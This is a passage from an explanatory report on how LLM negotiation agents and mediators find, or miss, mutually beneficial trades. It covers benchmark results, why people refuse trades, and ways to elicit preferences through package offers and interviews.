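In the first formula, Δ_f is how far the offer moved on term f, and d_f is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers. The sum covers the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. The second formula averages how far the offer moved in the agent's favour on its K most important terms, where the sign of the weight θ_k shows which direction favours the agent.

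An agent that trades well should have a positive score on both measures. When these agents made a concession, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. If only one agent had the other's list of priorities, that agent tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

However, the second score can miss a good trade. Suppose A moves from the even split to an offer that gives A early delivery and B early payment. A gains half the range on delivery and gives up half the range on payment. If K is 1, A's own gain is 0.5. If K is 2, the score is zero, although A would be 25 points better off. The two movements cancel because the formula leaves out how much more A cares about delivery than payment.

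A negative score can also be a normal part of bargaining. Negotiators often open with a high demand and then lower it, and the other side may respond to a concession with one of its own on its next turn. The evidence on final prices is more convincing because it concerns the deals the agents signed.

### Why a template didn't help

In the second experiment, some agents had to fill in a short planning template before every offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". When both agents were informed, the distance to an efficient deal was about the same with the template (0.058) as without it (0.053), and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. DeepSeek-R1's deals were slightly closer to efficient with the template, but all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

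In one exchange, two sensible plans interfered with each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller replied that it could include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer paired a concession with a demand, but the seller's reversed the buyer's requested increase without responding to the proposed exchange. The template made each agent plan its own next offer but didn't help it decide whether to accept, adjust or build on the other's package.

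The template also added little new advice, because the standard instructions already told agents to give up flexible items to win critical ones, and told informed agents to concede what the other side valued only in exchange for something.

Other parts of the instructions may have worked against trading. They told agents that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none, and that point was the worst possible contract. They also told agents that, once someone had made an offer, they should list only the terms they wanted to change. These instructions encourage agents to be accommodating and to bargain over one term at a time, so the same models might do better with different instructions.

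### Seeing a trade and carrying it out

A sees the trade when it realises that B would give up early delivery for early payment. To carry it out, A also has to make sure it gets the delivery date it wants in return for the payment terms B wants.

Suppose A knows B's weights and opens by conceding the payment terms, hoping that B will concede on delivery in return. B accepts the concession and proposes splitting the difference on delivery. If they also choose the location they both want, they reach the 45/90 deal, which has a higher joint value than splitting everything but leaves A 5 points worse off. The informed seller's results fit this pattern, since the total rose but the gain went to the other side. A could have protected itself by offering early payment only in exchange for early delivery, and withdrawing the offer if B asked for half of each.

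Researchers have found similar gaps outside negotiation. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model Gemma2 27B chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Its reasoning about which option to choose was correct 89% of the time, but models often fail to act on what they know, which the paper calls a "knowing-doing gap". *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that some failures in simple grid worlds also seem to come from how agents turn information into action, although its measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

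*PieArena* offers more direct evidence about negotiation, because it also tested the tracking part of its harness without the planning part. With tracking alone, 3 of 12 models captured significantly more of the possible gain in the job negotiation, compared with 6 when tracking and planning were combined. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 clearly improved only when the planner was added, which suggests that keeping track of the other side's wishes was not enough for them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained significantly from tracking alone and not from the full harness.

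The planner does more than the give-and-ask template. It receives its previous plan and a record of the other side's best offer so far. Its instructions to the agent are to resist worse terms, change tactics if the last round achieved nothing, and close once a deal is good enough. Planning across rounds may therefore help where a one-turn template doesn't, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

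### Different models, different weaknesses

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate failures of understanding from failures of action. It tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, in which an agent haggles over the price of one item for up to ten rounds. The other side is a program with a hidden price limit, a hidden level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Because price is the only issue, no integrative trade is possible, so the scores show how much of a fixed gain each agent won.

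Twelve of the models reached a deal in at least 95% of the games where one was possible, but the share of the available gain they captured varied more widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, but the lowest share of the twelve, 52%. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed almost as often and had the highest share, 69%. The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 52% of the possible deals and captured 19% of the gain. A simple rule captured 39% by conceding 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

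To find out why models fell short, the researchers ran some of them with three levels of information:

1. The agent saw only the other side's offers and messages.
2. It also received the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the hidden facts.
3. It received the hidden facts themselves.

They compared the results with a reference strategy calculated for this particular opponent. If U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the agent's average results at the three levels and U* is the reference result, then

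U* − U₁ = (U₂ − U₁) + (U₃ − U₂) + (U* − U₃)

The first difference on the right measures the loss from poor inference, the second measures the loss from uncertainty about facts that nobody could have worked out from the conversation, and the third measures the loss from poor action. For example, if an agent scores 50, 52 and 66 against a reference of 70, poor inference accounts for 10% of the 20-point gap, uncertainty for 70% and poor action for 20%.

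| Model | Poor inference | Uncertainty | Poor action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the last figure for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini come from subtracting the other figures in the row from 100%. The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.7 means that, once it had the hidden facts, it did better than the reference strategy, which is an approximation. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the perfect reasoner's probabilities than without them.

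Better information about the other side would therefore do little for GPT-4o-mini, which needs to make better use of the information it already has. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 used the facts well once they had them, unlike the informed agents in the car negotiation. They are newer models, but their task was also simpler. A seller who knows that a buyer will pay up to $70 can ask for nearly $70, whereas an agent with a list of priorities for ten terms still has to work out a trade.

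Running these newer models on the car negotiation would show which difference matters more. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, though newer models don't always bargain better. GPT-5.5 won 61% of the gain, up from 53% for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 won 66%, down from 69% for its predecessor.

More information can even make a model do worse. All 13 models won less when the other side's messages gave clues to its stance than when they gave few. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led models to concede too much. The informed sellers may have made a similar mistake by treating the buyer's wishes as requests to satisfy.

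### Would a mediator avoid the problem?

A mediator can put both halves of a trade into one proposal. If it asks A and B to accept or reject the 80/80 deal, neither has to concede first and hope for something in return. They also don't have to plan several rounds ahead, because accepting the proposal completes the trade.

The mediator still has to know what each side values and find a good deal. In the car negotiation, a program with the exact weights could easily find the deal with the highest combined score, because each agent's score is a weighted sum of separate terms. The program would settle each term in whichever way adds most to the combined score. For A and B, that produces the 80/80 deal.

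The search is harder when the value of one term depends on how the parties settle another. For example, a service plan may be worth more on one car model than on another. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator for such cases. The mediator asks both sides questions and searches for jointly profitable deals as it learns their answers, so it doesn't need their full preferences in advance.

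Proposing whole packages isn't enough if the proposer doesn't know what both sides want. The agents that Li and colleagues tested proposed a complete deal on every turn and still almost never reached an efficient one.

A mediator may also know both sides' priorities and still not suggest a trade. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a human seller and an AI buyer argued over a refund for a basketball jersey, two negative reviews and an apology. Some disputes had a human mediator with no professional training, and others had GPT-5. Both could see how each side had divided 100 points among the issues. The human mediators suggested a trade-off at 7% of their opportunities to speak and GPT-5 at 38%, even though the humans could earn a larger bonus for agreements that achieved more of the possible joint gain. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to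 make some compromises. GPT-5 made specific proposals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, with both sides posting neutral updates to their reviews.

The evidence that these suggestions led to better results is weaker. Disputants walked away from 47% of the disputes with GPT-5 as mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator, but these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's advantage in joint points seemed to grow with the room for trade, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

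The mediators in this study could only make suggestions in the chat. The disputants had to propose and accept the final deal themselves, so they could accept half of a suggestion and keep arguing about the rest. A mediator that submits complete deals for a yes or no would prevent this, but if one side refuses, the mediator has to decide what to offer next, so it needs a plan for several rounds too.

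## When is a trade that people pass up not a mistake?

If A turns down the 80/80 trade and holds out for an even split, A may have misread the deal, or A may care about something that the point table leaves out. An agent that attributes every such refusal to bias will sometimes push people into deals they are right to refuse. The agent can't tell which refusals are mistakes from records of what people accepted and refused.

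### What the points leave out

Negotiators care about the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation as well as its terms. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, call these consequences *subjective value*. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and working negotiators what had mattered to them in their negotiations. The answers fell into four groups: feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship.

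A is right to prefer the split only if these other things are worth more than 30 points to A. They can be if A and B will deal with each other again. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a two-round experiment in which people who felt better about the first negotiation did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after allowing for their first-round results. Those feelings also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while their objective results did not. If pressing for the trade would annoy B enough that A got 10 fewer points in each of the next four contracts, A would lose 40 points to gain 30.

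People also care about being treated fairly. Hollander-Blumoff argues in *Just Negotiation* that a fair process encourages people to accept negotiated agreements and stick to them. A might therefore object to a deal that an agent worked out without consulting A, even if the terms were good.

But people can value a relationship and still miss a trade by mistake. Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) had pairs of strangers negotiate a job within a company described as either egalitarian or hierarchical. Pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but ended with a better relationship. They may have chosen to give up points for goodwill, or they may have been so considerate that neither person pressed for what they most wanted. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu recall O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*, in which a husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the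 other a present, and the sales make both presents useless. Both act out of affection, but they would have been better off if they had talked first.

### When the offer itself offends

Some people refuse a trade because they find the exchange itself offensive. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021), a dissertation on mediation, gives the example of an employer who offers a Muslim employee a higher salary if she stops wearing her hijab at work. More pay might settle a complaint about overwork, but here it could cause moral outrage. Psychologists call such an exchange a *taboo trade-off*, one that trades something people hold sacred for money or another ordinary benefit.

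Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied such offers with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All participants opposed the compromises, such as giving up land or the refugees' right of return. Some also rejected any exchange, however much it would benefit their people. The researchers called them moral absolutists, and they made up 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students.

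Each participant responded to a hypothetical peace deal. A third saw only the basic compromise, a third saw it with an added benefit such as money, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. In one deal shown to the students, Palestinians would recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel. The added benefit was a billion dollars a year from Israel for ten years, and the symbolic concession was an Israeli apology and recognition of the Palestinians' right to a state.

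The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists but increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who were. Symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' anger, roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, but didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work. The participants reacted to imaginary deals, so the results don't show how they would vote on a real one.

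No choice of weights in A's point table could represent the absolutists' reaction. The score w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ adds up what A gets on each issue, so a gain on one issue can never make the whole deal worse, but the offer of money did make it worse for the absolutists. *Reframing sacred values* explains that people see the payment as an insult. An agent that relied on such a score would respond to their refusal by offering more money, which would make them angrier.

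Less extreme disagreements about values also lead to fewer trades. In Harinck and colleagues (2000), *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions, problem solving*, people negotiating about interests had stronger fixed-pie beliefs than people negotiating about what is right, but they also made more trade-offs and reached higher joint outcomes. The two results come from different studies, but together they suggest that the fixed-pie bias isn't the main reason people make fewer trades over values.

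People can still be wrong about whether their values conflict. In two experiments with 176 and 310 participants, *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (2020) examined negotiations in which the parties' values differed but were not opposed. Participants prompted to think in terms of values were more averse to trade-offs and offered more compromises. They also tended to see their values as clashing with the other side's, a mistake that resembles the incompatibility error.

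This resistance may also depend partly on how people see each other. In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) studied 127 pairs and found that those negotiating about values generally reached lower joint outcomes than those negotiating about resources. The pattern reversed when negotiators first thought positively about the other party.

### Risk and exploitation

A deal is worth its points only if both sides carry it out. In the 80/80 trade, A pays early and relies on B to deliver early. If B delivers late anyway, A gets only the 10 points for the location. Let q be the chance that B delivers on time. On average, the trade is then worth this much to A:

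80q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 70q

That is better than a certain 50 points only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If A trusts B less than that, A is right to prefer the split.

However, B might also miss the halfway date in the split, which would leave A with 15 points. If the chance of on-time delivery, q, is the same for both deals, the split is worth 15 + 35q points to A on average, and the trade is better whenever q is above 1/7, or about 14%. Risk is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse the trade when it is harder to carry out than the split, for example because B's factory can rarely meet the early date.

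Negotiation experiments seldom test this, because most end when the parties sign. Hemsley (2024), in *Opening the Negotiation System*, instead followed pairs through three sessions over three weeks. Participants represented a film studio and a visual effects company, and during the study the projected result for their film fell from a $40 million profit to a $52 million loss. Hemsley told some pairs to focus on creating value and others on claiming it.

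The pairs that focused on creating value generally signed better agreements. But they also built more trust, which seems to have made them more reluctant to abandon the film, especially when both companies shared the blame for its problems. This evidence is weak because the effect was borderline and disappeared in some alternative analyses. It also concerns how people bargained, so it doesn't show that a trade is riskier than a split.

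A may also refuse a trade to avoid revealing its priorities. If A jumps at the chance to exchange payment for delivery, B learns how much A wants early delivery. B could then hold out for the 45/90 deal, which is worse for A than the split. Suppose A thinks B will agree to the 80/80 trade with probability p and will otherwise force the 45/90 deal. Being open is worth the risk if

80p + 45(1 − p) > 50

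which requires p to be above 1/7. A would have to be very suspicious to stay silent here. If the best available trade were worth only 55 to A, though, p would have to be above one half, and ordinary caution would be enough to justify silence. In a transcript, a negotiator who conceals their priorities can look exactly like one who never noticed the trade.

### Why these reasons explain less in the laboratory

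In a typical laboratory task, the experimenter sets the participants' preferences by assigning points. Their partner is often a stranger, nobody has to deliver anything afterwards, and trading one made-up mineral for another doesn't violate anyone's principles. Participants may still want their partner to like them or treat them fairly, but a deal like the 80/80 trade is as equal as the split and better for both people.

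Failures on compatible issues, like those in Thompson's simulation, are the hardest to defend, because both sides want the same outcome and neither gives anything up by choosing it. Pretending to disagree about the location in order to "concede" it later in exchange for something else could be a sensible tactic, but the negotiators should still end up with the location they both want.

Some evidence also suggests that people miss trades because they don't think of them. Bazerman's executives said they hadn't thought of them, and in a study by De Dreu, Koole and Steinel, accountability led negotiators to more integrative agreements. If those negotiators had been avoiding trades for good reasons, thinking harder would probably not have changed their minds.

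Stöckli and Tanner's *Are integrative or distributive outcomes more satisfactory?* (2014) reports three experiments in which people negotiating over interests were more satisfied with integrative outcomes, while people negotiating over values tended to be more satisfied with distributive ones, even though these required them to give ground on what mattered most. Being satisfied with a deal isn't the same as choosing it, but the result for interests suggests that people will often take the better deal once they see it.

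### Why refusals can't identify their own cause

Outside the laboratory, A has no official table of points. Suppose A undervalues the trade by e points, perhaps because of reactive devaluation, and the trade also has a real cost of c points that the agent hasn't measured, such as damage to a friendship. A chooses the trade over the split only if

80 − e − c > 50

The agent can therefore infer from a refusal that e + c is at least 30, but not how much of it is error. If e is 35 and c is zero, A loses 30 points by refusing, but if e is zero and c is 35, refusing saves A 5 points. A refuses in both cases, but the agent should explain the trade if A is mistaken and stop offering it if A has a good reason to refuse.

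Collecting more decisions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose people's choices follow a logistic curve with a scale of 5, and people in A's position choose the trade over the split 27% of the time. A developer can then calculate that e + c is about 35. A million more choices would make the estimate of that total more precise, but the developer still couldn't work out e or c separately. Even an acceptance model that predicted the choices as well as possible wouldn't help the developer decide whether people were making a mistake.

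### Observations that can tell them apart

A developer can separate the error, e, from the unmeasured cost, c, by fully explaining the deal, which should reduce e without affecting c. The developer could show A what the trade provides on every issue, answer A's questions and then ask A to choose again. If the explanation removed all the error and the share choosing the trade rose from 27% to 50%, c would be about 30 and the original error only about 5. If nearly everyone who had refused the trade now chose it, most of the refusals were mistakes.

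If people still refuse, they may have a good reason, or the explanation may not have addressed their misunderstanding. Encouraging people to think differently can also change how they feel about a deal without making them trade. In *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts* (2022), Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel had 253 people negotiate online with a simulated counterpart and prompted some of them to be collaborative, curious and creative. The prompt led to more trades among people negotiating for practical benefits, but not among those negotiating over values, who still became more satisfied with the result.

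Explaining a trade can also pressure people. If an agent keeps explaining a trade until A agrees, A may have agreed just to end the conversation. A's choice is better evidence of what A wants if A can refuse again without having to defend the decision.

Another test is whether people later regret their choice. The developer would have to show A and B both deals before asking, since they might be content with the 50/50 deal only because they never knew about the 80/80 one. Even then, regret can be misleading. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite experiments in which encouraging people to aim higher improved their results but made them less satisfied. So someone who took the trade could be less happy than someone who settled for the split, without having chosen badly.

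Developers can also check whether people give the same answer when the same trade is presented differently. If A refuses the trade when B suggests it but accepts the same terms from a mediator, the terms were probably not the problem, unless A had reason to think B knew something A didn't. The experiment by Ginges and colleagues suggests a way to tell a principled refusal from a demand for more money. When the payment goes up, someone who wants more money should become more willing to agree, while someone who objects on principle may become angrier. Hypothetical offers would be safer for this test, since a real one could damage the negotiation.

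People who change their answer aren't always making a mistake. Scientific American describes research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people were more willing to sell their organs for transplants if they learned that this was the only way to prevent deaths. That information gave them a moral reason to agree, so changing their answer could be sensible. Inconsistent answers are better evidence of error when people have the same facts and reasons each time.

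## How can an agent learn what each side values?

An agent can learn more about B's priorities by offering B a choice of packages than by asking B to accept or refuse a single deal. If B accepts a single deal, the agent learns that the deal is good enough for B, but often not which part B values.

### What a yes or no reveals

The even split gives B half its points on every issue. B's weights add up to 100, so the split is worth 50 to B whether B cares most about delivery, payment or location. The agent therefore learns nothing about B's priorities when B accepts an even split, no matter how many accepted splits are in its data.

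B's answer to the 80/80 trade would reveal more, since B would probably accept only if it cared a good deal about payment. But someone has to think of the trade first, and a refusal would be ambiguous. B might care more about delivery, or it might like the offer but be holding out for a better one.

Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be B's weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ how far B gets its way on each issue, and r the lowest value B will accept. B says yes if

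v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + v₃b₃ ≥ r

Each answer therefore depends on B's threshold, r, as well as its weights. If B instead chooses between two deals both on offer, it compares their values, and r doesn't affect the choice. If B marks down everything A proposes by the same amount, that doesn't affect the choice either.

Yes-or-no answers can still reveal the weights if the agent varies its offers enough. Suppose the two sides have settled on the shared location. If B gets half of what it wants on delivery, it accepts once it also gets two-sevenths of what it wants on payment. If it gets everything it wants on delivery, one-seventh on payment is enough. Half the range on delivery is therefore worth as much to B as a seventh of the range on payment. Finding the two points where B switches from no to yes could take many offers, and the minimum total value B accepts would have to stay the same throughout.

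Even then, the agent learns only how B values one issue relative to another. It can use this to find trades that help both sides, but finding the deal with the highest joint value requires measuring both sides' values on a common scale.

### Three packages at once

Suppose A offers B a choice of three packages, all with A's preferred location. In the table, "5/7 of delivery" means a delivery date five-sevenths of the way from B's preferred date to A's.

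| A's share of delivery | A's share of payment | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to B, as A sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | None | 60 | 86 | 40 |
| 4/7 | Half | 60 | 54 | 40 |
| 3/7 | All | 60 | 21 | 40 |

A doesn't mind which package B picks. If A has the fixed-pie bias, it expects B not to mind either. B's clear preference for the top package is evidence against that belief. A didn't need to suspect a trade to get this evidence.

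The choice shows that B cares more about payment, relative to delivery, than A does, which is what A needs to know to trade in the right direction. It doesn't prove that B cares more about payment than delivery. Moving from the bottom package to the top one, B loses two-sevenths of the delivery range and gains the whole payment range. If delivery and payment together are worth 90 points to B, B prefers the top package whenever payment is worth more than 20 of those points.

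A can then ask for the rest of the delivery issue. A would gain 20 points and B would lose about 6, which would bring them to the 80/80 deal.

All three packages have the same location, so A can't learn from B's choice which location B prefers. To find out, A could offer the top package alongside an alternative that moves the handover to the other location and gives A 6/7 of delivery to compensate. Both are worth 60 points to A. The top package is worth 86 to B and the alternative 73, so B would choose the top package. If B wanted the other location as much as A wants this one, the top package would be worth 76 to B and the alternative 83, so B would choose the alternative.

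Offering equal packages carries the same risk as openness, because B may work out A's priorities from the packages and press for the 45/90 deal. A mediator can avoid this by presenting the choices to each side privately.

### Evidence on package offers

Negotiation teachers call this technique *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers*. Victoria Medvec and Adam Galinsky, two of its proponents, describe a software company that gave clients three options. They could buy the software for $1 million paid in 30 days, the same software for $1.5 million paid in 120 days, or an enhanced version for $1.35 million paid in 30 days. Clients reacted well and profits rose, though the offers may not have caused the increase.

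The experimental evidence is less clear. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Leonardelli and others that compared opening with one package and opening with several. Opening with several pulled the rest of the negotiation more strongly towards the opening offer, but the effects on joint gains were mixed. Offering several packages may therefore be a more reliable way to help the side making the offer than to help both sides.

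There is more research on multi-issue offers in general, meaning offers that cover at least two issues, with or without alternatives. Yao and colleagues pooled 42 samples with 1,728 pairs or groups of negotiators. Those who made multi-issue offers more often tended to reach higher joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), while those who made single-issue offers more often tended to reach lower ones (−0.23). The link with multi-issue offers was just as strong after controlling for how much information negotiators shared and how competitively they behaved.

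A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in joint gains. Causation may also run partly the other way, because two people who have already found a trade will naturally express it as a package. In older experiments, negotiators assigned to make only package offers did better than those assigned to settle one issue at a time. But settling issues one by one rules out many trades, so this doesn't show that people learned anything from the packages.

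Yao and colleagues ran two further studies of what people learned. They expected package offers, which cover several issues at once, to be especially useful to people who don't trust each other enough to reveal their priorities. In one study, 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers negotiated the sale of a television cartoon. Less trusting managers made more of their offers as packages. Pairs who made more package offers better understood which issues mattered more to whom, and pairs with a better understanding tended to have higher joint gains.

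Most early packages didn't contain the trade that would have helped both sides. The more successful pairs made more packages without the trade than other pairs did in the second quarter of the negotiation, and more packages with it in the last quarter. They seem to have learned from the packages that failed. For example, if B keeps revising its delivery date but never moves on payment, A can infer that payment matters more to B.

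In the other study, 69 pairs of Chinese students negotiated three issues for 15 minutes. The researchers told the negotiators in some pairs that their counterparts had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and told those in other pairs that their counterparts' honesty was uncertain. Package offers were about 19 percentage points more common among the less trusting pairs, whose joint gains were almost identical to those of the other pairs. The researchers assigned trust at random but not the use of packages, so the study is stronger evidence that distrust leads to package offers than that package offers make up for distrust.

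In both studies, package offers were associated with better understanding only among people with a "holistic" mindset, which the researchers measured by asking them which pictures were alike. People who focus on one issue at a time may not notice the pattern in a series of packages. An agent could instead calculate which issue weights best explain the other side's offers.

Negotiators can also find a trade without understanding each other. Yao and colleagues describe an old method in which a negotiator proposes several packages of equal value to itself, then moves down to slightly less valuable ones. Suppose A does this with its 27 possible deals, and B refuses anything worth less than 50. A starts with the deal worth 100 to itself and proposes the 80/80 trade by its seventh offer. If B instead accepts anything worth at least 40, it takes the 90/45 deal by A's fourth offer, and they miss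 the 80/80 trade. The method would be much slower with thousands of possible deals.

### Asking people directly

An agent acting for A has to know A's priorities before it can use them in a trade. Asking A in a short conversation may not be enough. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment mentioned earlier, Anthropic employees told Claude what they liked to read and ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ordering of a pair of books matched its person's 61% of the time.

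The agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of books right, compared with the 22 or 23 it would get by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. The agents in the car-sale experiment, by contrast, knew a good deal about what both sides wanted but used that knowledge poorly.

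A and B's example shows how much value such errors can lose. Suppose each side's agent correctly ranks delivery and payment for that side 61% of the time, and both agents get the location right.

| Agents' rankings | Chance | Likely deal | Worth to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37% | A gets delivery, B gets payment | 80 |
| One wrong | 48% | Split delivery and payment | 55 |
| Both wrong | 15% | A gets payment, B gets delivery | 30 |

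Each side averages 60.5 points, compared with 55 if the traders always split delivery and payment, so two skilled traders would capture only about a fifth of what the trade could add. When both were wrong, they would also sign a deal that A and B would each have refused. Real agents would probably do better, because noticing that somebody cares far more about delivery than payment is easier than ranking two similar novels.

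An interview can also miss a simple fact. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose deals were carried out. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste very well, but the interview hadn't revealed that he didn't need a second snowboard.

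Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. When the same item was sold by Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a substantial difference given the median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Each person gave only one interview, so the difference probably came from how well the models bargained rather than how much they were told.

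Only concrete interview answers made a detectable difference. People who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given. Once the researchers controlled for those prices, the instruction to be aggressive had no clear effect.

People's satisfaction was a poor guide to how well their agents had done. They rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. People might therefore rarely complain when an agent misunderstands them, so a developer who relied on complaints could miss the problem.

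*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that people vary significantly in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent in line with their own goals. If an agent relies on an open-ended interview, people who explain themselves badly may get worse deals than others using the same model.

### Interviews, choices and past behaviour

An interview is the best way to find out what the issues are. If an agent only asks B to compare packages that vary in delivery, payment and location, it won't learn that B also wants a service contract, but B might mention it if asked what would make the purchase easier. Interviews are less useful for measuring how much each issue matters, because people may call both delivery and payment "very important" without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

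An agent can measure how much each issue is worth to the other side by asking it to choose between packages, and a few well-chosen questions can be enough. Suppose the agent knows that delivery and payment are worth 90 points to B between them. It asks whether B would rather get everything it wants on delivery or everything it wants on payment. B chooses payment, so payment must be worth more than 45 points. The agent then offers everything on delivery or only a third of what B wants on payment. B still chooses payment, which gives it 23 points instead of 20, so full payment must be worth more than 67.5. These two answers narrow the range of possible values for payment from 90 points to 22.5, and three more would narrow it to less than 3. A real person might get a choice as close as 23 to 20 wrong, so the agent should repeat some questions in a different form.

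An agent can study B's past behaviour without taking up B's time, and B made those decisions with something at stake. If B regularly gives customers a discount for early payment, it probably values early payment. But past contracts also reflect what the other side offered, and B's needs may have changed since. The contracts are least useful if they are all even splits, for the reason given earlier. An agent could also wrongly conclude from a record of the first snowboard purchase that its owner wants another.

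The methods work best together. An agent could use past contracts to guess which issues matter, ask about them in an interview, and then use package choices to measure the trade-offs that affect the deal. It doesn't need precise weights for every issue. Once the agent knows that A cares much more about delivery and B much more about payment, whether B's weight on payment is 65 or 70 makes little difference.

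### When it pays to lie

A has little reason to mislead an agent that acts only for A, but may have good reason to mislead a mediator. Suppose a mediator asks A and B for their weights, removes every deal that would give either side less than 40 points by its own report, and proposes the remaining deal with the highest joint value. A could falsely report weights of 21 for delivery, 71 for payment and 8 for location, and B could falsely report 71, 21 and 8.

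| Who lies | True worth to A | True worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 90 | 45 |
| B only | 45 | 90 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

A gains 10 points by lying if B is honest, while B loses 35. If both lie, the mediator gives each side the issue it cares less about, and both refuse the result. A would have to know B's weights almost exactly to choose these numbers, so the lie is riskier than it looks. But a mediator can't assume people will be honest just because honesty is best for both sides together.

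Binding package offers reduce the problem. If B chose the package worth 21 to hide its interest in payment, A could accept and hold B to it. B can still refuse all three packages and wait for a better offer, so its behaviour isn't a completely reliable guide to what it values either.

Even a well-designed procedure can't always remove this problem. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a seller with one item and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only how likely each value in a range is for the other side. The two values are independent, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worth making. Both sides care only about their expected gain, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee that the item changes hands whenever the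 buyer values it more than the seller does.

Each side can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. A buyer who would pay $60 may get a lower price by claiming a limit of $50, and a seller may get a higher one by overstating the item's value. As a result, they sometimes miss a sale that would help both. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. It still captures about 84% of the possible gains, because the sales it misses are the ones with the least to gain.

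The theorem concerns one item sold for money, whereas A and B are negotiating several issues without a cash payment, so it doesn't prove that they must miss their trade. It also depends on the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlapping. If everyone knew that the buyer always valued the item at more than $60 and the seller always at less than $40, a fixed price of $50 would work every time.

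In some markets without money, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences. *The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) describes a procedure with this property, called *top trading cycles*, for people who each own one object and want one in return. Everyone points to the owner of the object they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. The result is Pareto-efficient, and nobody ends up with something they like less than what they brought.

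Project Swap's participants also brought one book each, so this procedure would suit a market like theirs. But it would not have solved the agents' main problem. If an agent misunderstood which books its person liked, the procedure would still give that person the wrong book.

When people have a reason to lie, outside information can help. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) studies markets in which buyers and sellers have private information and an institution compares their reports with a certified statistic about the whole market. The statistic has to be based on information from outside those reports. If any single false report would create a mismatch with the statistic, the institution can support honest reporting without knowing each person's true situation. A mediator between A and B has no such statistic for a market of two, but it could ask for other evidence. For example, if A claims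 to care mostly about payment terms, the mediator could ask to see A's production schedule, which might show that a late delivery would leave a factory idle.

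## How can an agent offer a better deal that people will take?

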